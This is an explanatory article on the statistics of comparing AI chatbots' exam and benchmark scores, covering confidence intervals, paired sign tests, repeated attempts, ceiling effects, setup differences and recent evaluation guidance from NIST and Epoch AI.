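$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

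The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing standard errors next to every score.

*Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Microsoft Bing Chatbots for GRE Test* (Abu-Haifa, Etawi and colleagues, 2023) gives results for 137 quantitative GRE questions. GPT-4 got 114 right, ChatGPT 79 and Bing Chat 67. GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT is 25.5 percentage points, with a margin of 10.4, giving an interval of about 15 to 36. ChatGPT's lead over Bing Chat is 8.8 points, but the interval of about −3 to 21 includes zero, so these results don't establish which of the two is better.

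Adding the 157 verbal questions, on which ChatGPT also led, narrows the interval to between −1 and 15, which still includes zero. If the 8.8-point lead were real, a test would need about 250 questions to have an even chance of confirming it, and about 500 for an 80% chance. The paper's table misprints ChatGPT's total as 97, which would hide this uncertainty by giving an interval from 11 to 33.

Some developers publish a margin of error for each model's score. A reader can get the margin for the difference between two scores by squaring the two margins, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. Meta reported LSAT scores of 77.4% ± 4.1 for GPT-4o and 80.0% ± 3.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The margin for the difference is therefore 5.7 points, more than twice the 2.6-point gap.

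The formula depends on an approximation that works best with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated exams with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals for a single score included the true value only 92.5% of the time. The GRE intervals are therefore probably a little too narrow, but GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT is large enough that it would still be clear with slightly wider intervals. For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods or, for a single score, the Wilson interval, which needs only a line or two of code.

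The interval applies to the wider set of questions like the 137, not to the 137 themselves. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treat performance on the two sets as different measures. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the publication, points out that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider set. The wider set matters more for most readers, because they will ask a chatbot questions that weren't on the exam.

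### Comparing the same questions

The formula treats the two chatbots as if they had taken different exams. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates why this is a weakness. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the 10-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that the second model is better.

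When two chatbots answer the same questions, a paired comparison counts only the questions that exactly one of them got right. If the chatbots are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that got each of these questions right. Under that assumption, the exact sign test gives *p*, the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. Researchers usually call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05.

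In the Korean test, Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 questions right, so every question that another chatbot missed counts in Claude's favour. Perplexity missed three:

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25$$

Two equally good chatbots would produce a split like that one time in four. ChatGPT missed 14, which gives a *p* of about 0.0001, so luck is a very poor explanation for that gap.

Jung also gives enough detail to compare the two free chatbots. Perplexity got 11 more questions right than ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered the English chart question that Perplexity left blank, and it may also have got one or both of the maths questions that Perplexity missed. The questions that only one chatbot got right therefore split 12 to 1, 13 to 2 or 14 to 3 in Perplexity's favour. Its lead is significant in all three cases, with *p* between 0.003 and 0.013.

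The GRE result is harder to settle because the paper doesn't list the answers to individual questions. Its scores by skill and question type show that ChatGPT got at least 17 questions right that Bing Chat missed, while Bing Chat got at least five right that ChatGPT missed. A split of 17 to 5 would be significant, with a *p* of 0.017. But the chatbots may have disagreed on more questions, and with the same 12-question lead, a split of 22 to 10 or more would not be significant. Nine of ChatGPT's 12 extra right answers were in data analysis.

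Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing their answers question by question typically halves the squared standard error. With that reduction, the margin of error for the difference between ChatGPT and Bing Chat would be about 8.3 points, just under the 8.8-point lead. The full results could show a margin larger or smaller than the lead.

Pairing helps because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Nguyen and colleagues ranked 18 Vietnamese exam papers by how well each model did on them. The rankings for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation between Qwen's ranking and the students' was only 0.04, so a paper's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

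Some exams rule out pairing altogether. The GMAT is adaptive, so two models don't get the same paper.

### Repeated attempts are not extra questions

Plevris and colleagues posed 15 original problems three times each. GPT-4 was right in 36 of 45 attempts and GPT-3.5 in 24, a lead of 27 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that lead would run from 8 to 45 points if the attempts had been at 45 separate problems, but from −6 to 59, which includes zero, if each of the 15 problems had been posed only once.

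The interval based on 45 questions is too narrow. A chatbot that can't solve a question usually fails every time, so its second and third failures add little information. For example, all nine attempts at a cubic equation with the solutions 2.5, 3.7 and 7.2 were wrong. The interval based on 15 questions is too wide, because averaging three attempts removes some of the luck.

Miller separates the two sources of chance. With *n* questions and *K* attempts at each, the squared standard error of a model's score is

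$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{attempts}}}{K}\right)$$

Here *V*<sub>questions</sub> measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and *V*<sub>attempts</sub> measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same question. More attempts per question reduce only the contribution of *V*<sub>attempts</sub> to the squared standard error. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, which makes *V*<sub>attempts</sub> twice as large as *V*<sub>questions</sub>. Asking each question three times instead of once cuts the squared standard error by 44%. Tripling the number of questions would cut it by 67%, which extra attempts alone can approach but not reach.

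Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of new models, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond 16 times. The model scored 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Treating the 3,168 answers as independent would have given a standard error of less than 1 point.

Extra attempts are still worth making, especially when both models answer the same questions. Wang calculated how large the gap between two typical models must be for a test of 164 programming problems to detect it. With one attempt per problem and no pairing of the models' results problem by problem, the gap must be 11 points. Either pairing the results or averaging many attempts lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

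### What has to stay the same

A score difference between two chatbots can be statistically significant even if the underlying model didn't cause it. GPT-4 beat Bing Chat by 34 points on the GRE's quantitative questions, with an interval from about 24 to 45, although both ran a version of GPT-4.

Anthropic reported 65% for the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, 10 points above Epoch AI's result. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in setup, but often can't identify the cause because testers don't report their prompt or temperature. This 10-point gap is larger than several of the gaps between rivals in the table.

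Before crediting a gap to the model, a reader should check that the testers kept these things the same:

- The version and date: Google changed Bard's model around the time that Plevris and colleagues tested it.
- The free or paid tier: the Korean test set a paid version of Claude against free versions of Perplexity and ChatGPT.
- The tools: Claude checked two of its Korean maths answers with Python, and Bard could look up puzzles that GPT-4 had to solve.
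- The prompt: a more detailed one raised GPT-4's bar exam score by almost nine points.
- The images: GPT-4 got 19 fewer questions right on Brazil's POSCOMP exam when it had to read them from Portuguese screenshots.
- The number of attempts: the Slovak physics pilot compared GPT-3.5's best answer out of ten with Claude 2's first answer.
- The marking: Claude Sonnet 5 judged more true-or-false statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B, but Vietnam's official rule gave Qwen more points.

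Faults in the marking software can also look like a weakness in the model. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options per question. The model often didn't put its answer in the required form, and the software gave it no marks for those questions.

GPT-5's score of 34% on GRE numeric-entry questions may be a similar case, because GPT-4 answered all 19 such questions correctly in a study by Abu-Haifa and colleagues two years earlier.

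### When both models get nearly everything right

An exam stops distinguishing between models when they all score close to the maximum. This is called the ceiling effect. If one model misses 1% of questions and another misses 3%, the second makes three times as many mistakes, but on a 74-question exam that is, on average, about two mistakes against one. The weaker model would tie with or beat the better one almost three times in ten.

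An exam's maximum score can also hide real progress. GPT-3.5 already had the top mark in three AP subjects, so GPT-4 may have improved in them without scoring higher.

Claude answered all 74 questions correctly in Korea, but its error rate on such questions could still be as high as about 4%, which is also the share that Perplexity missed. A model with a 4% error rate would get all 74 right about 5% of the time, since 0.96<sup>74</sup> is about 0.05. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, the usual margin-of-error formula fails here because it gives a perfect score a margin of zero. The Wilson interval allows for an error rate of up to 5%.

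On the true-or-false statements in Vietnam's exam, Claude Opus 5 was right 97.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 96.7%. By the unpaired formula, establishing a difference that small would take about 6,000 statements, and an exam paper has only 16. Nguyen and colleagues suggest also looking at how many points a model loses because its errors are spread across different questions, but on that measure the two models differ by less than 0.01 points per question.

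Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when scores are near the top of the scale. If two models are one question apart and the official answer to one question is wrong, as it was for the POSCOMP question about computer memory, that error may determine which model ranks first. The practical remedy is a harder exam, because a strong model misses so few easy questions that adding more of them is a slow way to find its mistakes.

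### What independent evaluators do now

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft guidance on testing language models automatically, which NIST published in January 2026 and opened for comment until the end of March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed advice in *Best Practice* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

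The network tells evaluators to work out beforehand how many questions they need, to run each question several times and to report a standard error or an interval with each score. Repeated runs are needed even at a temperature of zero, because answers can still vary for technical reasons. Evaluators should also record the model's version, the company that runs it and all the settings. They should avoid tests that no longer separate the best models, and turn off internet access unless the task requires it.

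Answers should always be marked the same way for every model. The prompt should also be the same if the aim is to compare models under identical conditions, but evaluators who want to measure the best each model can do may adapt it to each one. They should then adjust the prompt on one set of questions and take the final score from another. OpenAI did this for most of its multiple-choice exams in 2023, but it gave no margins of error.

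The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, including how large a score difference must be to be meaningful. Readers have to work that out from the number of questions and the published margins.

Epoch AI already follows much of this advice. It runs most models 8 or 16 times, depending on the test. It also publishes its settings and, for most tests, the models' full answers. Its charts show error bars of one standard error, which are about half as wide as a 95% interval. If two of these bars barely miss each other, luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

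Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the prompt and temperature. With 198 questions, these differences were not significant. Changing the software that gives a model its tools had a larger effect on a programming test, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Results also depended on which company ran an open model. Some companies returned cut-off or empty answers, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason.

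Ordinary error bars also leave out the uncertainty that comes from marking. Several recent exam studies use a language model to mark written answers, and a different marker or a reworded instruction could change the scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this effect in tests of safety and political ideology, and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Adding questions doesn't solve this, because the same marker's biases affect all of them. Evaluators can reduce the problem by averaging results across several markers and prompts.

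Percentiles need even wider margins, because the human scores are a sample too. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with people on 37 reasoning questions, and its best estimate places GPT-5 at the 98th percentile. After allowing for chance in the questions, the human sample and the model's attempts, the researchers were 95% confident only that GPT-5 was at the 86th percentile or higher.
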